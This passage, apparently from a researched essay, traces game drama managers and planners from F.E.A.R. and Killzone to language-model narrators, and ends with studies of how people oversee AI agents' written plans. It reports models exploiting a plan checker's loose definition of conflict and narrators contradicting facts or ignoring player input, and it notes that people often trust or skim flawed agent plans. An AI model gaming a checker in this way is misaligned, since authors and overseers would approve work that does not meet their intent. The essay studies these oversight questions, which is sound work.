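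Feedback from players doesn't fully solve this. Sharma and colleagues propose that a manager should learn which kinds of intervention each player dislikes. The man who resented being blocked would then get a hint towards the other ending instead, and he might be happier with that. But a manager that learns from complaints will favour whatever produces fewer of them, and people complain less both when they don't mind being steered and when they don't notice it. We couldn't tell from his ratings which was the case.

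One of the experienced players suggested that the manager instead offer its hints as extra actions that a player could choose or ignore. Sharma and colleagues thought this idea could be extended by making the manager a character, such as a companion who travels with the player. Players could then ask for guidance when they were stuck and decline it when they wanted to solve a puzzle alone. They would know that the companion was guiding them, but they still wouldn't know which ending it was guiding them toward.

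## What did commercial games keep?

Several studios put planners into commercial games, but mainly to decide what one character should do in the next few seconds. For the story, they relied on hand-written material and let a program decide, at most, when to use it and which characters to cast in it. Most drama managers ran in prototypes, where their inventors could repair them. A commercial game has to run in real time on ordinary hardware, and a team has to find its faults before it goes on sale.

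### How F.E.A.R. chose actions

F.E.A.R. (Monolith Productions, 2005) is a shooter in which the player mostly fights squads of soldiers. *Three States and a Plan* (Orkin, 2006) describes its planning method, *goal-oriented action planning*. Each character has a set of goals, such as patrolling or killing an enemy, and a set of actions, each with preconditions, effects and a numerical weight. The planner takes the most important goal and searches for the sequence of actions that achieves it with the lowest total weight. If no sequence achieves that goal, the planner tries a less important one. Orkin gave a soldier, an assassin and a rat the same two goals, to patrol and to kill the enemy. The soldier opened fire, the assassin dropped from a wall and lunged, and the rat kept patrolling because it had no way to attack.

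The developers used action costs to express preferences. *Agent Architecture Considerations for Real-Time Planning in Games* (Orkin, 2005) gives the example of a soldier with a loaded gun who can attack from where he stands or go to cover and attack from there. If every action costs 1, the planner chooses the direct attack, which costs 1, over the cover plan, which costs 2. Monolith wanted its soldiers to look intelligent, so it raised the cost of the direct attack to 5. A soldier then takes cover first whenever he can.

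Monolith's previous games had used *finite-state machines*, which list the states a character can be in and the conditions for moving between them. In No One Lives Forever 2, each goal had its own machine. Some unfit policemen had to stop for breath during a chase, so the programmers added a check to the chase machine, although no other type of character needed it. Late in development, the team decided that characters should switch on the light when they entered a dark room, and had to revisit every goal's machine. In F.E.A.R., the same change would have needed one new action and one new precondition on walking. Orkin says that the older method could have produced any single behaviour in the game, but that the combinations had become unmanageable, and Monolith had only one AI programmer.

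Monolith therefore chose planning largely because it made behaviour easier to correct. The drawback was that the planner could use an action where nobody had intended it. Orkin was surprised to see soldiers turn their heads to watch grenades land at a safe distance. The team had written that action for investigating noises, but the planner used it because it had the required effect and the grenades were too far away for the actions meant for them. Orkin liked the result, but a less suitable match would have been a bug.

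### Plans of one or two steps

In *Game AI Planning Analytics*, Jacopin (2014) logged the plans that three shooter games generated during play. The last two columns of the table are derived from his totals.

| Game | Planner | Plans logged | Plans per minute of play | Average actions per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F.E.A.R. | Goal-oriented | 6,679 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Killzone 3 | Hierarchical | 2,349 | 180 | 2.7 |
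| Transformers: Fall of Cybertron | Hierarchical | 8,751 | 247 | 2.2 |

The plans in F.E.A.R. were short even though Jacopin had learned not to rush in and kill all the enemies before the planner could generate interesting plans. Killzone 3's average plan length is somewhat inflated because each plan contains about one bookkeeping step. Without those steps, the average is 1.7.

F.E.A.R. got its more elaborate behaviour by replanning whenever something changed. In one of Orkin's examples, the player holds a door shut. The soldier tries to open it, then kicks it, then dives through a window, and each attempt comes from a new plan. Anyone could read one of these plans at a glance but would learn little from it about how the fight would go. Plans could also come quickly, at about four a second in Transformers.

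Totals were more useful than single plans. Jacopin's logs showed that F.E.A.R. had made 393 plans for one rat, many of them long after the player had left it in a tunnel. Half the actions in the logs occurred at most 22 times each in almost four hours of play, which made Jacopin wonder whether they had been worth building.

### Coordination the soldiers didn't have

Players admired how F.E.A.R.'s soldiers worked together, but the planner planned for only one soldier at a time. A simpler program grouped nearby soldiers into squads and gave them orders, such as for one to keep firing while the others moved to cover. Each soldier planned his actions to carry out the order, unless a more important goal, such as escaping a grenade, came first. The game had no flanking manoeuvre. If a wall stood between a soldier and the only safe cover he knew of, he went around it and came out beside the player,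 which looked like flanking.

The soldiers' shouted remarks strengthened the impression. The game chose these lines after the squad program had set the soldiers' actions. The last survivor of a squad would call for reinforcements, although Monolith had built no way for him to summon any. The player soon met more enemies anyway and assumed they had answered the call. One player wrote in a forum that the soldiers gave each other orders and "actually DO what they're told!" Orkin calls this "smoke and mirrors".

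The shouted intentions were easy to understand, but some of them corresponded to nothing in the program. Monolith's programmers could check the real plan, while players had to rely on the remarks.

Even the real plan didn't include every decision, because separate programs chose each soldier's target and weapon before the planner started. Some preconditions were also ordinary program code, such as a test for a safe escape route, so an action's list of facts didn't fully determine when a soldier could use it.

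### Killzone's hierarchical plans

Orkin noted in 2005 that designers sometimes want an exact sequence of actions, which is awkward to get by adjusting preconditions. A *hierarchical task network* planner makes this easier, because the author writes the methods it uses to break down each task.

Guerrilla used this approach in Killzone 2, a 2009 shooter in which every soldier's plan starts as the single task "behave". *A hierarchically-layered multiplayer bot system for a first-person shooter* (Verweij, 2007), a thesis from an internship at the studio, illustrates the approach with the task of eating. One branch of the method requires a fork and the next requires a spoon. The planner takes the first branch that works, so a character with both always uses the fork, and the method's author can reverse the preference by swapping the branches.

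The first Killzone chose among fixed sequences of actions. Verweij's thesis gives two advantages of planning instead: characters avoid starting a sequence they can't complete, and developers can add variations more easily. Planners usually list each action's effects on the world, but Guerrilla's methods didn't, because nobody could predict exactly what an action would do in the middle of a firefight. A reader of the plan could therefore see which larger task a step belonged to, but not which later step depended on it. Long plans also went out of date quickly, so the game replanned five times a second for each soldier and often dropped a plan before finishing it.

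The thesis argues that players must be able to recognise an enemy's strategy and learn how to answer it. Studios avoided characters that learn partly for this reason and partly because of quality control. The thesis gives the example of a friendly character who has to tell the player the final enemy's weakness. He has learned from earlier games that he gets shot soon afterwards, so he keeps quiet and the player can't win.

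Killzone 2's planner did not control the story either. Scripters could give a soldier orders that took priority over most of his own choices, perhaps so that the player would be the one to open a door and start the fight. Guerrilla kept this kind of planner for later games, and *HTN Planning in Decima* (Verweij, 2024) describes it as driving characters' high-level decisions in the studio's game engine.

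### Finding out why something didn't happen

Ubisoft Quebec replaced its bloated state machines with goal-oriented planning for Assassin's Creed Odyssey and then Immortals Fenyx Rising. Girard (2021), in *Postmortem*, reports that the team spent more time working out why something hadn't happened than why it had. A finished plan doesn't show why something didn't happen, so the developers logged every option the planner tried, with its cost and unmet conditions. For the second game, they also logged why the planner had not considered certain actions at all. Guerrilla's *Out of Sight, Out of Mind* describes the same shift in debugging, from "what" to "why?" or "why not?".

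Developers couldn't use the logs to find a consideration that nobody had included. Ubisoft's programmers had assumed that a character should always choose the best option for the situation. The costs took no account of variety or pacing, so an enemy would keep choosing the same excellent sword stroke and look broken or stupid. Short of time, the team added a random amount to each cost in Odyssey. In Immortals, the planner recalculated costs as it searched, so the same action could have different random costs in different branches, which made comparisons between plans unreliable. The developers then raised or lowered an action's cost depending on when the character had last used it, and Girard says this worked much better.

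Designers had to give up the total control they had over state machines. Ubisoft judged that designers didn't need that control if the planner could handle some of the complexity, but the company still limited the actions available to the planner. A character in a fight, for instance, could plan only with actions from the fighting set, which also saved processor time.

### Pacing, quests and storylets

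Left 4 Dead sends four players through a city full of zombie-like "Infected". Booth's *The AI Systems of Left 4 Dead* lists replayability and dramatic pacing among the developers' goals. The game's AI Director serves these goals by controlling where and when enemies appear. According to TechRaptor's *10 Years of Left 4 Dead*, the Director estimates how intense the action is from the damage players take and the number of Infected they kill, then cycles through phases of build-up, peak and relaxation. It gives struggling players fewer enemies and more first-aid kits.

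The Director serves a similar purpose to Façade's tension curve, but it has no plot for a player to break, so it has nothing to repair. A developer who knows the Director's rules can predict how it will react when players are struggling, but not what story the players will tell afterwards.

Skyrim's Radiant Story system does handle plot, one quest at a time. An author writes a quest with roles called aliases, and the game fills them with characters and places that meet the author's conditions, as UESP's *Bethesda Tutorial Radiant Quests* explains. To start an encounter when the player approaches a suitable spot, the game tries quests at random until it finds one whose conditions hold, according to *The Challenges of Writing Non-Quest Narratives* by Beyond Skyrim, a group that builds add-ons for the game. Quests with roles to fill resemble UNIVERSE's plot fragments, but nothing in this procedure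 looks ahead to a later quest.

A *storylet* is a piece of authored content with conditions for when the game may use it, and Façade's beats work in much the same way. Emily Short (2012) reports in *GDC 2012 Talk on Dynamic Dialogue* that Valve applied a similar idea to single lines of speech in Left 4 Dead 2. The game uses the most specific rule that matches the situation and falls back on more general ones, so a writer can add a remark for characters attacked at the circus without changing their other lines.

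*Bringing Interactive Storytelling to Industry*, by Crystal Dynamics engineer Daniel Kline, is the fullest developer's account of storylet-like pieces. Kline modeled his Encounter Manager on five people who ran tabletop role-playing games. It chooses among short plot threads by theme, then picks a piece of the thread that raises the pace slightly. When the thread ends, the pace drops and the process starts again. The threads worked best with only three or four pieces. In tabletop tests, most players who had tried both the program and a human game master thought the program imitated the human successfully, though this finding comes from informal questionnaires.

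Each piece is easy to read alone, but the order depends on the player, so Kline ran randomised simulated players and checked the resulting sequences for gaps and mistakes. Developers could also reproduce a fault exactly, because the same inputs and random seed always gave the same story.

### Why full story planning stayed rare

Kline wrote in 2009 that the obstacles to adoption were the risk of a new way of making games, designers' ingrained habits and the lack of a pressing commercial need. He had reason to present these as matters of attitude because he was promoting an alternative, but he had also tried his system in several game projects.

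His experience suggests that authoring effort is not a complete explanation. Encounters were generally quicker to build with his system, because a designer could write each one without considering those around it, and cutting a room caused little rework. The Beyond Skyrim team, however, says that many similar projects do without such systems because they are hard to set up and need so much content. A story planner would also need a domain model of the whole plot, which neither system had.

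Speed limited planning in games. In *Offline Planning with Hierarchical Task Networks in Video Games*, Kelly, Botea and Koenig proposed planning in advance because games have little processor time and memory to spare. By 2014, Jacopin considered real-time planning in games a solved problem. That was true of plans with two or three actions, but planners that model motives and beliefs could still take minutes to generate a short story. Unlike F.E.A.R.'s planner, though, a drama manager doesn't have to finish within a single frame, and it can prepare branches beforehand. Speed therefore better explains why characters' plans were short than why stories had no planner.

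Demand was probably weak as well, since a studio has little reason to pay for a better plot manager if players can't tell it is there. Orkin remarks that F.E.A.R.'s soldiers reminded many people of the marines in Half-Life, a game seven years older, and that players seemed happy with so little progress. In Kline's tests, no player noticed that the program had run out of material several times and left an encounter empty or generic.

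This also makes commercial choices poor evidence about oversight. A studio might reject a planner that its designers could supervise well because the planner wouldn't increase sales, or keep one that was hard to understand because players enjoyed the fights.

Testing and control seem to me the most likely remaining reasons, but this is an inference. None of these developers describes building a full story planner and abandoning it as untestable. They do describe keeping the story under direct control while giving characters more freedom. Monolith's designers still scripted story events, and Guerrilla's scripts could overrule the planner. A failed story plan may also leave the player unable to finish the game, whereas when a soldier's plan fails, the game makes another within moments and the player may not notice.

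## What changes when a language model runs the story?

Somebody has to write a domain model for a story planner, which probably helped keep planners out of commercial stories. A language model can improvise a plausible response to almost anything a player types, so the author no longer has to anticipate every action. Kelly, Calderwood and colleagues write in *There and Back Again* that language models produce fluent prose, which planners can't do, but are hard to control and understand compared with planners.

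Researchers have tried to get the advantages of both language models and plan-based systems by combining them. The model can guide a planner's search, write a plan for people to edit, perform an author's script, or invent new actions inside a symbolic story world. Each arrangement keeps part of the story in a form people can read and leaves other decisions to the model.

### Guiding a planner

A planner that searches forward needs to estimate how far each unfinished story is from its ending. Standard heuristics do this under the simplifying assumption that a fact, once true, stays true. A fact that already holds has distance 0. Any other fact has distance 1 plus the smallest distance to the preconditions of any action that produces it. To combine the distances of several facts, the heuristic h⁺ adds them, and hᵐᵃˣ takes the largest.

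Suppose the author of Little Red Riding Hood wants Granny to be inside the wolf and the wolf to be dead. Getting Granny inside the wolf takes two actions, because the wolf has to meet Red before he can find and eat Granny. Killing the wolf takes one. So h⁺ estimates that three actions remain, which is correct, and hᵐᵃˣ estimates two. Neither estimate accounts for whether the hunter has any reason to shoot.

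In *Language Models as Narrative Planning Heuristics*, Senanayake and Ware (2025) tested whether a language model could estimate the distance to a story's goal better than standard heuristics by taking motives into account. They described an unfinished story to GPT-4o mini, asked it to reach the goal in as few actions as possible, and used the number of actions in its answer as the estimate. To find the true distances, they ran exhaustive searches of up to three days on each of 11 small story problems. The model was rarely more accurate than the standard heuristics. In the earlier *Planning Stories Neurally*, Farrell and Ware used a language model to suggest only the next action, which the planner then favored over the alternatives. This helped in most of their test stories.

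In both systems, the planner still checks every precondition and finds a reason for every character's action, so a bad suggestion from the model wastes time but can't produce an invalid story. The model still influences which valid story the planner finds first, and its preferences don't appear in the finished plan. IPOCL's preferences didn't appear in its plans either, but a reader could look them up in a printed list of penalties, and no such list exists for a language model.

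*Narrative Planning Using LLMs as a Model of Action Believability* (Senanayake, Ware and Birchmeier, 2026) gives the model more control. Its planner, Halberd, uses much of Sabre's code, but where Sabre searches for an explanation of each character's action, Halberd lists the possible next actions and prompts a model to pick the ones that make sense. If Tom is at the market and wants a potion, the model might pick the action where he buys it and leave out the one where the merchant attacks him. Halberd would then explore only the purchase, while Sabre would explore both actions and start separate searches for Tom's reasons and the merchant's.

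Halberd examined far fewer unfinished stories than Sabre but took longer overall. Readers found the actions of Halberd's characters sensible less often than those of Sabre's, but had no significant overall preference for either planner's stories. Senanayake and colleagues tested four openly available models, and a stronger model might judge characters better.

A Halberd story still consists of actions the author defined, in an order that works, but the language model now judges whether the characters have reason to take them. Sabre backs each action with a plan that a program has checked, whereas Halberd provides only the model's approval and a brief explanation in prose. Halberd also discards every action the model rejects, so an author who reads the finished story can't tell which alternatives the model ruled out.

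### Could a model replace the planner?

Wang and Kreminski (2025), in *Can LLMs Generate Good Stories?*, had language models do all the planning. They described three story problems in ordinary language, listed the allowed actions and asked for complete plans. A program then checked the plans against formal definitions of the problems. The Secret Agent problem requires only that each action be possible. Aladdin also requires characters to have motives, and Western requires a conflict between characters' plans. Each model had 30 attempts at each problem.

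| Model | Secret Agent | Aladdin | Western |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 13 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 0 | 2 |
| o1-mini | 28 | 0 | 6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30 | 15 | 6 |
| o1 | 30 | 14 | 20 |

GPT-4o's successes on Secret Agent rose from 13 to 29 when a program carried out each action as the model chose it and reported any error. But symbolic planners were much faster. Glaive solves Aladdin almost instantly, while o1 took about 100 seconds per attempt and failed more than half the time.

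These models are now old, and current ones would probably succeed much more often, so how the plans failed is more useful to know than how many failed. Most of o1's failed Aladdin plans were physically possible, but some characters acted without a valid motive. The model often relied on motives that the plan had not established, despite instructions in the prompt not to. A human reader could easily miss this, because readers also supply motives that a story leaves out.

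Some of the Western plans exploited the definition of conflict. In larger versions of the problem, several adventurers need medicine from one shop that doesn't have enough for everyone. A conflict can involve steps that never happen, and the checking program didn't require those steps to be possible. Some plans therefore had adventurers think about taking the medicine without travelling to the shop. In others, one adventurer suffered repeated snakebites and used up the supply. An author who relied only on the checker would have approved the plans that passed, and a more capable model wouldn't necessarily avoid such shortcuts.

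### Writing a plan for people to edit

*Fabula* (Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues, 2026) describes a writing app from Google DeepMind. The app has no player, and its developers use the term "drama managers" for the programs that prompt a language model to plan and write a script. The plan gives each scene's events, setting and social situation, and what the audience should learn and feel. It divides each scene into beats of a few lines each. It can also record what each character wants, what obstacles they face and what they would lose by failing. A writer can edit any of these entries or ask for a change in ordinary language.

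People can read this plan without knowing what a causal link is. Mirowski and colleagues interviewed experts and held writing sessions, with 42 participants in all, and many praised how well Fabula handled structure. The plan was harder to correct than to read. One writer complained that whenever Fabula rewrote something, "it would rewrite the whole structure". Another changed scene 3 so that a character was locked up, but found the same character still free in scene 6.

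A missing record of dependencies could explain why one change spread too far and the other not far enough. Fabula's plan lists events without recording which ones rely on which, so the model has to infer what a change affects. In a partial-order plan, locking the character up would break any link that kept them free for scene 6, and the planner would detect the break. After the complaints, Fabula's developers let writers lock parts of the plan against rewriting. This prevents unwanted changes but doesn't carry a wanted change through to later scenes.

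Fabula also revises the plan automatically if a writer adds a contradictory action to the script, unless the writer has turned this feature off. A close match between plan and script therefore doesn't show that the plan guided the writing. However, Fabula saves a new version of the project after every instruction, so someone could compare versions to find out whether the plan or the script changed first.

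The model also fills in whatever the writer leaves open. Several participants who deliberately gave no details about a character's background got white characters by default. Explicit requests didn't always work, and one participant couldn't get the model to make a mother evil.

The developers compared versions of Fabula with an automatic score, much as earlier researchers had used evaluation functions. A language model rated each story against 63 guidelines, such as whether the conflicts escalate, and averaged the ratings. The improved scorer's preferences correlated at 0.83 with people's overall preferences. But some experts wanted more absurdity and less predictability, and Mirowski and colleagues acknowledge that a score designed to reduce inconsistencies might filter out the oddities that experienced writers value. Each guideline is easy to read, but as with the Anchorhead formula, an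 author can't tell from reading them which stories will get a high average.

### Performing an author's script

In *OPEN-THEATRE* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the story's author writes the plan and language models perform it. The author divides the story into scenes and gives each one a background, motivations for the characters and a set of plotlines. When the players and characters complete the plotlines, the next scene begins. In a story adapted from *Detective Conan*, a woman named Masako is supposed to hand out towels to people stranded by a typhoon. If the player asks why she seems nervous, the model has to answer in character and still have her hand out the towels.

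A monitor shows developers the current script, the characters' memories and the prompts that the system sends to its models. The script and the instructions based on it are therefore explicit, but how a model gets from Masako's motivation to her next line is not.

Xu and colleagues compared three ways of organising the models, all with the same memory system. A single model that controlled everything scored 4.6 out of 5 for adherence to the plot, but only 3.4 for character consistency. Separate models for each character, under a director, scored 4.0 for adherence and 4.6 for consistency. A director with one model for the whole cast scored 4.3 on both. This resembles the old choice between strong story and strong autonomy, but the evidence is weak. AI agents played the games and GPT-4o graded them. The adherence score also covered how engaging the story was, so it doesn't show how many of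 the scripted events happened.

An author can also provide a looser script. *A Survey on LLMs for Story Generation* (Teleki, Bengali and colleagues, 2025) describes StoryVerse, in which the author writes plot points with prerequisites. For example, a character might be able to go on holiday only after falling in love with another character. The system then generates the detailed actions in response to what the player does.

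### Does the narrator keep to the script?

In *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a stricter test called NCP-Bench (Narrative Commitment Preservation). They used a language model to turn 100 film synopses into story worlds, which experts reviewed and corrected. Each world has a ledger of facts that are true at the start (about 17 on average), a sequence of about 15 plot steps, and about 12 fixed commitments. A commitment may require a condition to stay true, one event to come before another, or a goal to be achieved. In the *Iron Man* world, the ledger records that Tony Stark hasn't started building his armour, and one commitment requires his captors to force him to work for them before he secretly builds it.

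The model being tested is the narrator. Gemini 2.5 Flash plays a difficult player who sees only the story so far and tries to disrupt it, for example by flying away in armour that doesn't exist yet. A separate auditor, also Gemini 2.5 Flash, checks whether each response contradicts the ledger, breaks a commitment, or fails to deal with what the player tried to do. The narrator may block an action if it acknowledges the attempt and explains the outcome. If the auditor finds a conflict and confirms it on a second check, the run ends. Otherwise, the auditor updates the ledger and play continues until the story reaches all its required goals or 100 turns have passed.

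GPT-5.2 did best, but it got through 20 turns without a conflict in only 42% of the worlds. If the risk were the same on every turn, that would mean about a 4% chance of a conflict each time the narrator responded.

| Narrator | Average turns | Plot steps completed | Runs with a fact conflict | Runs with a broken commitment | Runs with ignored player input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.9 | 9.9% | 40% | 24% | 31% |
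| GPT-4o mini | 24.8 | 10.6% | 64% | 32% | 11% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 16.8 | 13.2% | 68% | 33% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.9 | 15.4% | 55% | 32% | 23% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 7.9 | 12.1% | 65% | 47% | 12% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.9 | 10.3% | 66% | 54% | 11% |

The percentages in a row can add up to more than 100 because one response may contain several kinds of conflict. Long runs didn't necessarily complete much of the plot. In *Iron Man*, GPT-5.2 lasted 73 turns but completed only one of the 13 plot steps. A narrator can avoid breaking a plan by hardly advancing it, so the length of a run alone is a poor measure of whether the narrator followed the plan.

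When these failures occurred, the narrator's prompt included the commitments, the current facts and the current plot step, along with the narrator's earlier responses and the player's latest input. NCP-Bench therefore tests mainly whether a model follows a plan it can read, rather than how well it guesses a hidden one. Ma and colleagues state at one point that the prompts contained the whole sequence of plot steps, but their outline of the narrator's prompt lists only the current one. If the narrator saw only the current step, it would have had to infer some of what came later.

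The prompt also made advancing the current plot step the highest priority and told the narrator to work on that before honouring any part of the player's request. The auditor then penalised narrators that ignored the request. Some of the conflicts over player input, including GPT-5.2's 31%, may have occurred because narrators took this instruction too literally.

Other failures are harder to blame on the prompt. In the *Alien* world, the ledger listed Dallas on the bridge, but a narrator put him in a doorway and wrote, "He's not on the bridge. He's here, waiting," without explaining how he had got there. In *Casino Royale*, the player pointed out two suspects to security, and the narrator made both vanish as if they had never been there. This contradicted what the player had already seen, whereas Robertson and Young's planner rewrote the past only in ways that fitted everything the player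 had observed.

Ma and colleagues added HiAgent, a system that organises and summarises a model's memory, to GPT-4o mini. Broken commitments fell from 26% of runs to 4%, but ignored player input rose from 13% to 38%. Factual contradictions barely changed, from 60% to 59%. Ma and colleagues suggest that the summaries lost details of what the player was trying to do. The result resembles mediation by intervention, except that nobody designed this system to override the player. An overseer who checked only for broken commitments would have missed the increase in ignored input.

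The task was easier for GPT-4o mini with a cooperative player than with a difficult one. Its average run rose from 22 to 46 turns, and broken commitments fell from 26% to 9%. Nineteen of the 100 runs reached the turn limit, compared with three before, but none achieved all the required goals.

The auditor seems reasonably reliable. Experts reviewed the final results of 100 GPT-4o mini runs and disputed only four of the reported conflicts, though their review was better suited to finding false alarms than conflicts the auditor had missed earlier in a run. The measured rate of broken commitments also depends on the auditor, ranging from 26% to 41% across the three that Ma and colleagues tried.

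To show that the task was possible, a person narrated *Iron Man* against the difficult player. The narrator completed all 13 plot steps and every required goal in 19 turns, without a conflict, but this was only one person and one film. The models tested also date from early 2026 or before, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so 42% shouldn't be taken as the limit of what a model can do now.

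### Inventing actions during play

The managers in *Creating Hybrid Interactive Narrative Systems with LLM* keep an explicit world state but let a language model add to the actions that can change it. The player types a command, and the model looks for an existing action that matches it. If it finds none, it writes a new one, with preconditions and effects in the same form as the author's. The manager carries out the action if its preconditions hold, and the new action stays available for the rest of the session.

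Clerc, Sallak and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Narrative Paradox through Formal Models and Properties in Interactive Narrative*, define simple measures for comparing such managers:

- The *acceptance rate* is the share of the player's proposals that the manager applies unchanged.
- The *event rate* is the share of everything that happens that the system, and not the player, brings about.
- The *islands rate* is the share of the author's required states that a session passes through.
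- The *completion rate* is the share of sessions that reach the goal.

If a player makes eight proposals, and the manager applies six and adds four events of its own, the acceptance rate is 6/8 = 0.75 and the event rate is 4/10 = 0.4.

Clerc and colleagues first compared a manager that could invent actions with one that allowed only actions the author had written. In their version of Little Red Riding Hood, the player is the hunter and the goal is for Granny to have the cake. The island requires the hunter to kill the wolf while Red or Granny is inside it. Letting the manager invent actions raised the acceptance rate from 0.11 to 0.49, but lowered the completion rate from 0.88 to 0.41 and the islands rate from 0.61 to 0.42.

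*Creating Hybrid Interactive Narrative Systems with LLM* compares three managers that can all invent actions. The open manager accepts what it can from the player and sometimes adds a random event. The repair manager does the same until no action or event is possible, then searches for a way to continue the story. In the third, the model also plays the other characters, who each get a turn to act or propose something new. Each score below is an average over 100 sessions, and all but player agency combine two measures. Author intent, for example, combines the islands rate with the share of events that the author wrote.

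| Property | Open | Repair | Autonomous characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player agency | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| Manager's control | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Author intent | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Robustness | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

The repair manager uses a method called Monte Carlo tree search. The model suggests events that could happen next, and the program tries out random continuations to see whether any reaches the goal. It then has to choose between events that have worked well so far and events it has hardly tested. It does so by following the event with the highest value of

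R/N + c√(ln M / N),

where N is how many times it has tried the event, R is how many of those trials could reach the goal, M is how many times it has visited the preceding situation, and c sets how much it favours less-tested events. With c = 1 and M = 12, an event that succeeded in 6 of 10 trials gets about 1.10, and one that succeeded in 1 of 2 gets about 1.61. The program therefore tests the second event further, despite its lower success rate.

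This repair raised the completion rate from 0.52 to 0.80, but it reduced player agency and did not measurably improve author intent. This may be because the search rewards only reaching the goal, and the model writes the events the search uses. If the hunter shoots the wolf too early, the model could write an event in which a passing neighbour takes Granny the cake. That would complete the story without anyone being eaten or rescued.

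With autonomous characters, the story kept almost none of the author's design, and the author intent score fell to 0.04. This measure is strict because any event the model invents lowers the score, even one the author would have liked. Agency was highest in this setup because the player could still act every turn, but the agency score counts accepted proposals whether or not they made a difference.

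GPT-5 mini played the hunter and was also the language model in every manager, so the player and the manager may have shared habits that a human player wouldn't have. All the sessions used the same small story. The results show that the designs behave differently under these conditions, but not how large the differences would be under others.

### A record is not a plan

Clerc and colleagues use the word "plan" for the sequence of states that a session passed through. This sequence looks much like a story planner's output, since every action has explicit preconditions and effects. But a planner produces its plan before the story begins, when an author who objects to Granny being eaten can still remove that step, whereas a session's record shows the step only after it has happened.

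The record also matches the system's behaviour by definition, because it consists of whatever the system did. An overseer learns more when behaviour matches a plan made in advance, because it could have departed from the plan. A reader can use the preconditions to work out how past events depended on each other, but the record doesn't include the manager's goal. The open manager may not have had one, since it picks its events at random.

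When the model writes an action's preconditions during play, meeting them is much weaker evidence that the author would have allowed the action. An author writes preconditions before knowing who will attempt the action, so those preconditions can rule an attempt out. Here the model writes them after reading the player's command and the current state, and the manager then checks that they hold. Suppose the hunter tries to talk the wolf into giving up meat. The model might require only that both be alive and in the same place. The action passes, and the manager records that all its preconditions were met, though nobody decided whether wolves in this story can be persuaded. The check shows only that the action is consistent with the model's own description of it.

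Effects have the same weakness. If the model fails to record that the wolf has given up meat, he can eat Granny on the next turn and the record will still look consistent. TALE-SPIN's rules also left out conditions, but the set of rules was fixed, and its programmers could examine and repair it between stories. These managers can add a faulty rule mid-session and use it at once.

Explicit effects allow a kind of control that free-form narration does not. The manager has a new action's effects before it applies them, so a program could reject any action that broke one of the author's rules, such as a rule against bringing the dead back to life. The three managers check preconditions, but none checks effects against such rules. The repair manager makes a plan in the ordinary sense, selecting a whole sequence of events before the first one happens, but it carries out the plan immediately without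 showing it to anyone.

A system that produces only text gives an overseer less to inspect. Clerc and colleagues point out that AI Dungeon, a commercial text game, has no comparable world state, so an overseer who wanted one would have to reconstruct it from the prose. NCP-Bench's auditor does this by updating the ledger after each response. The ledger is one model's interpretation of another model's text, and the narrator may not have relied on any of the facts in it.

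A language model could instead write the domain model before anyone plays. In Kelly and colleagues' system, as Wang and Kreminski describe it, a language model generates the story domain and a planner solves it. An author can then inspect the actions in advance, and the planner can't add new ones during the story. But the system can't invent an action when a player tries something unexpected, and the author still has to notice any precondition the language model left out.

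## Do the written plans of today's AI agents pass the same tests?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model chooses an action, such as opening a file or booking a flight. A program carries it out, and the result becomes part of the model's next input. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex have a "plan mode", in which the agent reads the code, writes a plan in ordinary language, and waits for the developer's approval before editing anything.

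An AI agent's written plan can look much like a story planner's, with numbered steps towards a goal, but it is only one piece of text in the model's input. The model generates each action from the plan together with the user's request, file contents and error messages. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) call such plans "advisory" in *From Plan to Action* because nothing enforces them, and expect their influence to fade as the rest of the input grows.

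### Can people spot a bad plan?

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks. The agent, built on GPT-3.5, wrote a plan and then turned each main step into one action in a simulated environment. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, correct the actions, do both or do neither. They all said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. The researchers counted an answer as well judged if the participant trusted a flawless plan or distrusted a flawed one.

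| Task | Flaw in the agent's plan | Well-judged answers, across the four groups | Correct results when nobody could intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | Both exchanges are in one step | 11–27% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | A step suggests the wrong action | 11–21% | 78% |
| Television repair | A step suggests the wrong action | 3–10% | 44% |
| Alarm | None | 80–97% | 95% |
| Flight booking | None | 82–90% | 98% |
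| Trip to Japan | None | 75–85% | 6% |

Three of the six plans were flawed, so a person who trusted every plan would have been right half the time. People in the two groups that couldn't edit plans were right 51% and 50% of the time.

The scoring was strict, because the flawed credit card plan usually still led to a correct payment, so people had some reason to trust it. The currency plan failed more clearly. The agent could perform only one action per step, so it always missed one of the exchanges. The tutorial had explained this rule, yet at least 80% of the people who couldn't edit the plan trusted it. The plan for the trip to Japan was sound, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that broke the user's requirements, so even people who judged the plan correctly would have been wrong about the result.

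Prompting people to think harder about a plan has had mixed results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues showed 214 people AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which had a planted error such as a missing step. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step, another had to consider what would happen if a key step failed or changed, a third did both, and a fourth just clicked to continue. The assumptions group accepted flawed work less often than the what-if group, but not significantly less often than the group that just clicked. A regression that adjusted for differences between participants put the groups in the opposite order, with the assumptions group least accurate. It also reversed which tasks were hardest, so it may have had right and wrong answers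 swapped. Until this is resolved, the experiment is weak evidence for either kind of prompt.

Professional developers don't necessarily read plans closely either. In *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026), ten software practitioners described how they review plans. Six skimmed them, limited the time they spent on them or moved straight on. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they expected to check the code later or could undo the change. One said that repeated requests for confirmation had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a preliminary study of 12 people, found that participants could describe reduced oversight but didn't always recognise it at the time.

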